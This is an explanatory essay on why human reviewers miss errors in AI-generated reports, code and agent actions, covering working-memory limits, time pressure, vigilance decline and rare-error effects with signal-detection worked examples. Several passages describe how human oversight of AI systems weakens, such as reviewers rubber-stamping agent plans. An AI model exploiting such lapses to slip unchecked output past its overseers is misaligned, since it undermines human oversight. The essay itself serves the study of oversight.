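# How cognitive overload makes errors in AI output harder for human reviewers to detect

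## What reviewers of AI output must do, and where attention runs short

Generative AI systems write reports, summaries, legal drafts and computer code, and much of that output goes to a human reviewer, who must accept, correct or reject it before anyone relies on it. The models still make things up and draw conclusions that do not follow, usually in the same fluent prose they produce when they are right. Finding these errors takes attention and memory. Cognitive overload occurs when a task demands more of these than a person can supply, so that part of the task is done badly or not at all. An overloaded reviewer may miss errors that they would have caught with a lighter workload.

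Suppose a hospital manager has half an hour to review a generated report on nurse staffing. The report contains about 200 claims that she could check separately, which leaves nine seconds for each. A citation on page 4 is to a journal article that does not exist. A second error spans three pages. According to page 2, wards with a new rota lost fewer nurses than wards without it, and according to page 5, only fully staffed wards adopted the rota. Both claims are true. The conclusion on page 9 is that the rota will keep nurses in the understaffed wards. The earlier pages don't support this, because full staffing, rather than the rota, may be why the adopting wards kept their nurses.

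### An invented source and a conclusion that does not follow

The citation is a hallucination, meaning content that a model presents as fact but that it made up or that its source does not support. Researchers have never agreed on one definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, describe how the meaning shifted from text that is unfaithful to a supplied document, to claims that are false about the world, and then to outputs that break instructions or contradict themselves. The first two senses matter most to a reviewer because they require different checks. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. A reviewer who has the article can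 compare the two. The hospital manager has no such document, so she has to leave the report and search for the journal article. If the search takes two minutes, it uses up the time she had for thirteen claims.

She also has to decide to search. Kim and colleagues point out that a confidently worded error gives the reader no cue to check it, and the survey evidence suggests that some people wait for a cue. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a US survey of 1,503 people, 890 of whom gave usable answers to an open question about checking. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, and 11% said they check when something looks suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they already know. The researchers warn that this habit fails when the only errors are hard to spot. The respondents were members of the public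 describing their own behaviour in May 2025, and the survey neither manipulated nor measured cognitive load.

The conclusion on page 9 is a logical error because it does not follow from the preceding steps, whether or not it is true. Some writers also count such errors as hallucinations. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish the two and illustrate the difference with the sentence "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the supplied material gives 1955, the sentence is ungrounded, and the reader can see the error by glancing at the material. If the earlier steps say only that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the sentence is invalid, and the reader has to add the numbers to find the error. Invalid steps can also lead to a correct final answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of mathematical reasoning in which invalid workings with correct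 answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

The manager needs outside evidence to detect the invented article, but not to detect the flaw in the rota argument. She could confirm every figure on pages 2 and 5 against the hospital's records and still approve page 9. To catch the flaw, she must keep adoption, staffing and departures in mind together and notice that the comparison covers only one kind of ward.

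Omissions are even harder to detect. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, contrasts a fabricated citation, which a lawyer can look up, with a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out. Nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research, not by reading the draft more closely.

### Working memory and cognitive load

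People use working memory to hold and manipulate a small amount of information for a few seconds. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* says the information lasts roughly 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing it. The classic estimate of working memory's capacity was seven chunks, plus or minus two, where a chunk is whatever the person treats as a single unit. Later work lowered the estimate to about four. Psychologists still disagree about the number, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* raises the possibility that it depends on what one counts.

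For logical errors, a narrower limit matters more, which is how many things a person can relate at once. To see that A is greater than C, for example, a person must relate the fact that A exceeds B to the fact that B exceeds C. Relational complexity theory measures reasoning by the number of things that must be related at once, and *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* gives the limit for young adults as four entities in a single decision. Relating things is a different demand from remembering a list, although *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations* notes that researchers often conflate the two. The rota argument already relates three variables. If the report had also counted departures in different years for the two groups of wards, the manager would have been at the limit.

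People work around the limit by segmenting, which means splitting a problem into parts and handling them in turn, or by chunking, which means combining several variables into one. Both have drawbacks for a reviewer. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed. A driver can read speed off a dial as one quantity, but while thinking of it that way cannot consider how it depends on distance and time. A manager who checks the report sentence by sentence has segmented it. One who remembers page 2 as "the rota works" has chunked it, and no longer has in mind the condition on that page that would have revealed the problem on page 9. The underlying research used reasoning and planning tasks, so applying it to reports is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

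Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on attention and working memory. The best-known account comes from education. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) divides it into intrinsic load, which comes from how many elements of the material interact, and extraneous load, which comes from how the material is presented and what the task makes people do with it. In the staffing report, the dependence between rota, staffing and departures creates intrinsic load. Scattering this information over pages 2, 5 and 9 adds extraneous load, which a better layout would remove.

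Intrinsic load also depends on what the reader already knows. Sweller and colleagues give the example of the word "characteristics", which a fluent reader of English retrieves from long-term memory as one element, while a beginner has to assemble it from squiggles. The tight limits on working memory apply to new information and largely vanish for material that a person knows well. A specialist in nurse staffing may recognise the rota argument as an old mistake and need almost no effort to process it. The same page can therefore overload one reviewer and bore another, so we can't predict a reviewer's load just by counting words or claims.

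Many of the founding experiments of cognitive load theory did not try to measure load, as Sweller and colleagues acknowledge. The experimenters designed teaching methods that should reduce load, and took better learning as support for the theory. Applied carelessly to reviewers, the same reasoning becomes circular, because the missed errors that overload is supposed to explain are also the only evidence of overload. Avoiding this requires a measure of load that does not depend on the errors, or an experiment that deliberately imposes load.

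### How researchers measure load

The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which researchers at the US space agency developed in the 1980s. After finishing a task, people rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. Strictly speaking, the index measures workload, meaning how much a task seems to demand of the person doing it. Workload is an engineering concept, distinct from cognitive load, which comes from the study of learning. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic TLX* that papers on human-computer interaction often blur the two.

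Ratings are easy to collect, and Sweller and colleagues defend simple rating scales as sensitive to small differences in effort. But ratings record how the work felt, usually after it is over, and Sweller and colleagues also report that a single rating at the end is higher than the average of ratings taken along the way. Ratings sometimes move in the wrong direction. In a driving study, *When Context Dominates* (2026), the experimenters manipulated load by giving some drivers an N-back task, in which a person must keep comparing the current item with one several places earlier. These drivers rated mental demand, effort and frustration lower, and their own performance higher, than drivers with no extra task did. Perhaps the task relieved the tedium of waiting to take over the car. Anyone relying on the questionnaire alone would have concluded that the memory task made the job easier. Matthews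 (2019) suggests that such ratings may describe how people perceive themselves and be only loosely connected to how they are processing the task.

A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The reviewer presses a key at every tone while reading the report, and slower presses suggest that the reading is taking up more of her capacity. But the tones add load of their own, so in a study of missed errors they might cause some of the misses. Slower presses also don't show whether the load comes from an intrinsically hard argument or a badly laid-out page.

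Physiological signals avoid the interruption. Researchers have tried pupil size, eye movements, heart activity and electrical activity in the brain. According to Kuo and colleagues, the field has not agreed on which is most reliable. In an experiment that Sweller and colleagues describe, pupil dilation rose with load in young adults but not in old ones, which would matter in an office with a wide range of ages.

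Speed and error rate are the crudest measures of cognitive load. A reviewer under heavy load can work harder and keep her error rate steady for a while, so a steady error rate may hide a rising load. As Kuo and colleagues also note, there is no universal score above which load becomes overload. A high rating shows that the work felt demanding, but calling it overload requires evidence that part of the work suffered.

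### The same misses from two different causes

Counting missed errors is not enough to judge whether the work suffered. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separately measures how well people distinguish errors from correct material and how readily they report errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for people who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring in the same way and lists poor interfaces, too little time and lapses of attention among the obstacles to detection.

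A reviewer who flags a false claim scores a hit, and one who lets it pass has a miss. Flagging a true claim is a false alarm. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the usual formulas to people checking AI-assisted work. With hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

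where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is how well the reviewer tells wrong content from correct content. The criterion, $c$, is how much suspicion she needs before she flags something.

Suppose 10 of the staffing report's 200 claims are false. When the manager has a free afternoon, she flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. These rates convert to z-scores of 0.84 and −1.28, so $d'$ is 2.12 and $c$ is 0.22. Under load, her hit rate drops to about 65%, which can happen in two different ways.

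| | d′ | Criterion | False claims missed (of 10) | True claims flagged (of 190) | All claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 2.12 | 0.22 | 2 | 19 (10%) | 90% |
| Load lowers sensitivity | 1.20 | 0.22 | 3.5 | 39 (21%) | 79% |
| Load raises the criterion | 2.12 | 0.68 | 3.5 | 8 (4%) | 94% |

In the middle row, true and false claims have started to look alike to her. In the bottom row, she can tell them apart as well as ever but wants stronger grounds before she speaks up. She misses the same number of errors in both rows. Her overall accuracy rises in the bottom row because most claims are true and she now challenges fewer of them, so an employer who tracked only accuracy would think that load had improved her work. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes research on AI-assisted decisions, because measures of accuracy and of agreement with the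 AI do not show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require.

The remedies differ too. If the criterion has risen, asking her to flag more freely can restore the original eight catches and 19 false alarms. If sensitivity has fallen, the same request restores the eight catches but produces about 68 false alarms, more than a third of all the true claims. In that case, she would need less load, better evidence or a clearer layout.

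A high criterion may be reasonable. Peh and colleagues give a formula in which the best threshold depends on how common errors are and on the stakes for true and false claims. With 19 true claims for every false one, and equal stakes on both, a reviewer with a $d'$ of 2.12 would do best to flag so rarely that she caught only 37% of the false claims. The unhurried manager behaves as though the stakes on a false claim were about twelve times those on a true one. At a criterion of 0.68, the ratio is about four and a half. When every flag takes minutes that she does not have, some of that shift could be a sensible way to save time rather than a failure of attention.

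Ten false claims are also too few to assess an individual reviewer. A reviewer whose real hit rate is 80% will catch six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight, just by chance. Peh and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity across several checking tasks and scoring false alarms as well as hits, since a test that counts only hits rewards people who flag everything. The formulas also treat each claim as a separate judgement, which suits a list of citations better than an eight-page argument, and they don't count omissions.

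### The overload argument

The case that overload makes AI errors harder to detect rests on four premises:

1. Detecting errors uses attention and working memory, which are limited.
2. Reviewing AI output demands a lot of them.
3. When they run short, reviewers miss more errors.
4. Reviewers often do not notice that this has happened.

Decades of memory research support the limits in the opening premise, though expertise loosens them. The evidence that reviewing AI output is especially demanding is weaker. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes a "cognitive gap" that opens when output contains more information and more relationships than a researcher can hold and examine at once, but it assumes this load and does not measure it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the same case about agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their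 own. Overseers have to follow plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can properly read them. This is a position paper, and it too infers the load from the nature of the task. In interviews reported in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one software practitioner said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it", and added that AI had not eased the load. This evidence is self-reported and includes no comparison with reviewing a colleague's code.

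*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that better models may not reduce the demand on reviewers, because accuracy eases only the judging part of the work on each item, while the number of items can grow. If AI triples the applications reaching a review agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. The argument depends on volume growing faster than accuracy improves, which will happen only in some workplaces. Even so, a lower error rate per page does not by itself prove that the reviewer's job has become lighter.

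Experiments can test the link between a shortage of attention and missed errors more directly than the other links. They impose load, usually through time limits or long, monotonous monitoring sessions, and count both hits and false alarms. The link might not hold, because reviewers may compensate with extra effort, or protect the claims that matter most and let the trivial ones go. Misses can also rise for other reasons, such as automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without weighing other evidence.

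If reviewers noticed when they were no longer checking properly, overload would be largely a scheduling problem. The manager would hand the report back at the end of her half hour and say that she had properly checked 60 of the 200 claims. But some evidence suggests that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of people verifying an agent's work. With a wordy step-by-step display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. This shows that a reviewer's confidence can rise without her accuracy rising. The studies didn't test whether overload has the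 same effect, because they varied the display and not the load.

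## Time pressure

A reviewer is under time pressure when she has less time than her checks need. That time varies by task, so researchers have to find out how long a task takes before they can set a limit that creates pressure. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), Zhi, Kumar and Lee found that people with no limit took about 20 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay, so they treated 10 minutes as too little time and 30 as plenty. An expert who finishes in 10 minutes because she needs no longer is working fast but isn't under time pressure. Time pressure also differs from fatigue, which builds up over a long spell of work, because a deadline can put pressure on a reviewer who has just started.

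A hurried reviewer can try to do every check faster, or she can skip some and do the rest at her usual pace. Part of the review suffers either way, but only trying to do every check faster increases her cognitive load at each moment.

### Why faster answers are less accurate

People who answer faster usually make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off and often explain it with models in which someone judging a claim gradually accumulates evidence for and against it, some of it misleading. Given enough time, she waits until the evidence clearly favours one side. A deadline forces her to answer sooner, based on whichever side has more evidence at that point.

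In the simplest version, true claims push the tally up by an average of $v$ per second, false claims push it down by the same amount, and random noise of size $s$ disturbs it. After $t$ seconds the average tallies for true and false claims are $2vt$ apart, while the noise has spread each of them by $s\sqrt{t}$. Sensitivity is the gap divided by the spread:

$$d'(t) = \frac{2vt}{s\sqrt{t}} = \frac{2v}{s}\sqrt{t}$$

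Halving the time therefore lowers sensitivity by about 29%. It may also shift the reviewer's criterion, because any initial leaning towards "true" has more influence when she has taken in little evidence.

The formula assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate and is equally good throughout. In a review, the first evidence is probably a feeling that the claim is familiar, reads smoothly or sounds plausible, and evidence from checking a source comes later. Since models write fluently whether or not they are right, a reviewer who must answer from her early impressions may have very little evidence of whether the claim is correct.

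### Headlines with and without a deadline

Sultan, Tump and colleagues measured sensitivity and the criterion separately in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022). They showed 760 American adults 32 news headlines each, half of them true, formatted as Facebook posts. One group of 382 had no time limit. The other 378 had six seconds to judge each headline and lost a small bonus if they overran. The limit was fairly mild, since people in a pilot without one had taken a median of 6.9 seconds.

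Under the deadline, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6%, or about one extra mistake per 32 headlines. Sensitivity fell from 1.44 to 1.17, a drop of 0.26 (95% credible interval 0.18 to 0.34). Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, and the deadline shifted response bias, which corresponds to the criterion, by only 0.05 towards "true" (interval −0.02 to 0.13). Like the manager whose sensitivity falls under load, the hurried participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, so urging them to be more suspicious would not have solved the problem. The experiment manipulated time but did not measure cognitive load.

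The results give less support to the idea that hurried people rely more on familiarity. Participants were much more likely to believe a headline they thought they had seen before, but the deadline slightly weakened this effect. Sultan and colleagues suggest that hurrying may have made the headlines feel harder to process, reducing the ease that makes a statement seem true.

*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) reports a test of time pressure in daily life. For two weeks, 110 students at a German university received three phone notifications a day, each linking to a newly published news item. They saw the original text, a paraphrase or a false version that GPT-4 had written from it. In the timed condition, the text disappeared after seven seconds. Otherwise it stayed beside the questions.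 Participants always had unlimited time to rate the item's accuracy from 1 (extremely unlikely to be accurate) to 5 (extremely likely).

Across 4,189 ratings, the time limit raised the perceived accuracy of false items by 0.22 points (standard error 0.06). Ratings of true items fell by 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. Without the limit, false items were rated 1.09 points below true ones, so the limit narrowed the gap by about a quarter. This experiment also manipulated time without measuring cognitive load.

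In both experiments, time limits made true and false items harder to tell apart. Sultan and colleagues found that accuracy dropped about equally for true and false headlines, whereas in the phone experiment only ratings of false items changed reliably. If time pressure only reduced sensitivity, belief in true items should fall about as much as belief in false ones rises. The phone ratings look more like a loss of sensitivity plus a slight general lean towards belief, averaging 0.08 points. Sultan and colleagues' interval for response bias allows for a small lean in the same direction, so both results could be right. An earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues, which Sultan and colleagues describe, resembles the phone pattern. When people had time to revise their hurried answers, they believed false headlines less but did not believe true ones more. They had given those hurried answers while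 doing a second mental task as well as facing a deadline, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to time.

The phone study is closer to reviewing AI output, because a model had inserted the falsehoods into otherwise real news. But its timed participants had to rate the text from memory, while the others could reread it, so some of the 0.22 points may come from forgetting the wording rather than reading it too quickly. Reviewers in a hurry can normally still see the text.

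### Deadlines when an AI has already answered

Pathologists estimate by eye what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests need a minimum share to work. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an estimate from an AI system. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

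The experimenters counted a case of automation bias whenever an expert was on the correct side of a 25% threshold when working alone but crossed to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements both with and without the countdown. The experiment therefore found no difference, but even if every judgement were independent, these counts would be consistent with a true rise or fall of about four percentage points.

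Time pressure brought the experts closer to the AI. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the system's, their average rose from 0.49 to 0.55. In cases of automation bias, their final estimates were also further off, by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, Rosbach and colleagues did not test that difference for significance. They attribute the heavier reliance to mental strain, which they did not measure.

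Relying on the AI was reasonable overall. Working alone, the experts were off by 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points, so on average hurried experts with AI did better than unhurried experts without it.

Two more papers analyse what appears to be the same experiment, so they add detail more than independent support. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues modelled each final judgement as a mixture of the expert's own estimate and the AI's. Time pressure increased the AI's weight, although the expert's estimate still counted for slightly more. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues examined confirmation bias, here the tendency to follow the AI more closely when it agrees with one's own mistaken estimate. They expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency,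 but it seemed to weaken it.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues used logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. Everything they needed was on the screen, which makes it easier to see whether a deadline damages reasoning, because the deadline could shorten their reasoning but couldn't stop them from looking anything up. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the rest of the time.

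In an experiment with 316 people, half worked with a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. When the AI's advice appeared with the puzzle, untimed participants gave the same answer as the AI in 41% of the cases where it was wrong or second-best, and timed participants did so in 59%. Average accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%, because the AI was usually right. When participants had to answer before seeing the advice, the increase in matching answers was smaller, from 36% to 44%, and Swaroop and colleagues call it marginal.

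Their other experiment, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, found no significant rise in agreement with poor advice (51% to 56%, p = 0.13). People who had worked against the timer tended to keep working quickly after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If reviewers behave the same way, relaxing a deadline may not immediately restore careful checking.

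Some results point the other way. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw the AI's recommendation and then had a limited time to reconsider. Cutting that time usually made them rely on the AI less. The findings may differ because people under a deadline favour the most readily available answer. They would then keep an answer they had just committed to, but adopt the AI's more often if they saw it before forming their own. The pathologists had made their unaided estimates weeks earlier, so the AI's number was the one in front of them. Someone reviewing a generated report usually has the AI's answer in front of them too.

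### Does a deadline worsen judgement or remove the lookup?

The participants above judged headlines, which are single short claims, mostly from what they already knew. A reviewer can open the cited article, so her evidence arrives much less steadily than in the formula. A search for a citation may turn up nothing for two minutes and then answer her question. If the deadline comes before the search ends, she gains almost nothing from it.

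Suppose a report has 20 citations, 4 of them invented, and the hospital manager needs two minutes to search for each one. Without searching, she can spot 30% of invented citations by how they look. In 40 minutes she can check every citation and find all 4 invented ones. In 10 minutes she can check only 5, and if she picks them at random, she will catch about 1.9 of the 4 on average, including those she spots by eye. Her measured sensitivity (d′) falls, although she is as good at judging a citation as before. A drop in d′ under a deadline therefore doesn't show that a reviewer's judgement got worse.

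There is some evidence that people check less when time is short. In the main experiment by Zhi and colleagues, 393 people played city councillors considering a company's offer over polluted water. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and most had access to a chatbot for some or all of that time. With 30 minutes, participants were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of the documents, and they consulted more of them while writing. The extra time helped less when people had the chatbot from the start. Among participants with 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for those who never had it. A longer deadline therefore gives people more time to check, but they may not use it for that.

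The chatbot also had advantages. In the 10-minute condition, people who could use it only at the beginning scored 3.8 on their essays, while those who could use it only near the end scored 1.9. The researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's answers, so the experiment shows how people used their sources but not how many AI errors they missed.

Programmers behaved similarly in *Offloading Score* (2026). Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues had 40 freelance developers build small web applications with AI tools in either one hour or four. The one-hour group reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of classified interactions, compared with 11.9% in the four-hour group, and rejected it in 15.6%, compared with 22.8%. Developers may have checked the output they reused, and the researchers did not count missed defects. NASA-TLX ratings of load were almost the same in the two groups, at 3.63 with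 one hour and 3.56 with four (p = 0.88). This is consistent with the hurried developers handing work to the AI or skipping it instead of straining to do it all, though the groups were small.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links an AI's answers about scientific papers to the supporting passages. Over half of the participants said lack of time was a barrier to using it properly, and one reported having "spent less time revising and checking the results". All of them had a guideline of about 20 minutes, so there was no unhurried group for comparison. The discussion in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) suggests that participants may also have accepted plausible answers quickly to manage their time during its 15-minute tasks.

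Time pressure must do more than prevent lookups, because the puzzle-solvers had nothing to look up and still accepted more bad advice under the timer. Finding a logical error in a report is more like solving those puzzles than like checking a citation. With the rota argument, for example, a deadline leaves the reviewer less time to think. Time pressure probably lets fabricated facts through mainly by preventing searches, and logical errors through mainly by cutting reasoning short.

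None of these experiments tests that directly. A suitable experiment would plant invented citations and invalid reasoning steps in the same report, vary the time allowed and whether reviewers could search, and record which sources they opened. If hurried reviewers missed only the citations they had never looked up, the skipped lookups would be enough to explain the misses. If they also missed errors in passages and sources they had opened, the deadline would have harmed their judgement too.

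## Fatigue, monotony and rare errors

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss errors because she is worn out, the work is monotonous, or errors are so rare that she no longer expects them. People call all three fatigue, but they have different causes. Depletion is a loss of capacity after long effort, such as the hospital manager might feel on her sixth report of the day. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection during a long watch for infrequent signals, and it can begin within minutes even in someone well rested. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. Sleep should help the depleted manager, but it won't remove the low-prevalence effect, because errors will still be just as rare.

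### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and had strong reasons to stay alert, they missed more signals as their flights went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a pointer step round a clock-like dial and report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern, usually with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

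Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on how well people were doing reduced or removed it, but urging them to pay attention had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field's first 75 years.

Psychologists still disagree about whether long watches lower sensitivity or raise the criterion. In most of the early studies that used signal detection theory, people reported fewer real signals and raised fewer false alarms, which points to a stricter criterion. Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them.

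Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity when false alarms are already close to zero. Suppose a watcher with a $d'$ of 4 raises her criterion from 1 to 1.5. Her hit rate drops from 84% to 69%. Her false-alarm rate also drops, but it was already below one in 500 non-signals, so the experimenter sees only the loss of hits. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For some participants, they added other animals as lures, which drew more false alarms. Comparing responses to targets and lures, they found that the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not. Fraulini and colleagues dispute both the method and the conclusion.

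Some recent analyses also account for lapses, periods when the watcher isn't paying attention. In one large dataset, allowing for lapses removed the evidence that sensitivity had fallen. A reviewer who has stopped taking in the text flags neither real errors nor correct passages, so her results can look like those of someone with a strict criterion. Asking her to flag more freely wouldn't help, because she has no suspicions to report.

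The clock test is an imperfect model of document review because the pointer's double step is over in a moment, while a false claim stays on the page. *The vigilance decrement* reports Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that detection does not decline when the signals remain in view. Mackworth's results therefore probably apply better to someone watching an AI agent's actions scroll past than to the manager with her staffing report. If the watcher must also compare each action with what the agent did earlier, the task has both features that Parasuraman linked to a loss of sensitivity. That is an inference from experiments that used tones and flashes, not AI agents.

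### Does vigilance fail from overload or from boredom?

One account of the vigilance decrement is that continuous monitoring uses up attention faster than the watcher can restore it. Eventually she has less attention than the task demands, which makes the decrement a form of cognitive overload. The rival account is that the task is too dull to hold her attention, so her mind wanders or she responds without thinking. On this account the decrement isn't overload, because she has spare capacity that she isn't using on the task.

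Some results support the overload account. When the events people must inspect come faster, they detect fewer signals and their performance declines more steeply. Jerison had people watch three displays at once and found that performance declined from the first signal. But Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed signals throughout. Warm and colleagues also found that a more demanding task could prevent the decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a possible compromise from Loeb and colleagues, in which extra demand helps up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returns.

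The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain by simple depletion, because answering the phone interrupts the watch but is hardly a rest. Craig offered an explanation that needs neither overload nor boredom. He suggested that people start out expecting too many signals and respond less often as they learn the true rate, and he found support for this in the results of 30 published studies. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation covers all the findings and that several causes often operate together.

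Repeatedly approving AI output can resemble a monotonous watch. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed 10 software practitioners about reviewing the plans that coding agents produce before starting work. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Pressing Enter takes almost no working memory, so habit explains this better than overload does. The interviews did not measure load or missed errors.

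### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search simulated baggage for target objects and varied how many bags contained one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Other researchers found the same effect with much simpler displays, such as a letter T among Ls. The 2005 experiment did not measure cognitive load.

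Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport security officers and drivers among those who show it; drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. In some experiments where at most one display in ten contains a target, untrained observers miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

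The rarity of a particular kind of target also seems to matter. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were looking for 78 kinds of item, which is closer to a reviewer's task than searching for a single shape. A manager who often finds wrong dates in generated reports might keep catching them while missing a kind of error she has hardly ever seen.

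*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes these searches from vigilance experiments. A radiologist's image stays in view until she chooses to move on, as a report does for its reviewer, so she can't miss something by blinking at the wrong moment. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually lowers both hits and false alarms, which suggests a stricter criterion, and that people also give up sooner on displays without a target. A reviewer could likewise notice an odd citation and let it go, or stop looking before she reaches it. Some misses in the laboratory also occur because people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon.

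Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments that varied how often targets appeared in the material people labelled. Rarer targets led to more misses, both by individuals and when the researchers combined people's judgements. In one condition, where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and collecting more judgements did not reduce the misses. If three reviewers each miss 55% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 57%. Acting on any single flag would cut that to 17%, but it would also mean acting on every reviewer's false alarms.

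### What happens as models make fewer errors

If the effect seen in visual search also occurs with text and code, each remaining error will become harder to catch as models improve. This is an extrapolation, but signal detection theory predicts part of it even when reviewers stay attentive.

Return to the unhurried manager, who had a $d'$ of 2.12 and missed 2 of the 10 false claims in a report of 200. Suppose a better model reduces the false claims from 10 to 2. Her sensitivity stays the same, and so do the stakes she places on true and false claims. The best criterion rises by the logarithm of the change in the odds, divided by $d'$:

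$$\Delta c = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{99/1}{19/1} = \frac{1.65}{2.12} \approx 0.78$$

The old model makes 19 true claims for every false one, and the new model makes 99. With the new model, the reviewer's criterion rises from 0.22 to 1.00 and her miss rate rises from 20% to 48%, but she raises about 4 false alarms instead of 19.

| | Claims reviewed | False claims | Share missed | False claims missed |
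|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, one report | 200 | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Better model, one report | 200 | 2 | 48% | 1.0 |
| Better model, three reports | 600 | 6 | 48% | 2.9 |

Her miss rate more than doubles, yet about half as many false claims get past her in each report. Total misses fall whenever the number of errors shrinks by a larger factor than the miss rate grows. In the baggage experiment, targets became fifty times rarer and the miss rate rose fourfold, so the same number of bags would have produced about a twelfth as many misses. The miss rate also cannot exceed 100%, so a reviewer who starts by missing 20% of errors cannot miss more in total once the errors fall to a fifth of their former number.

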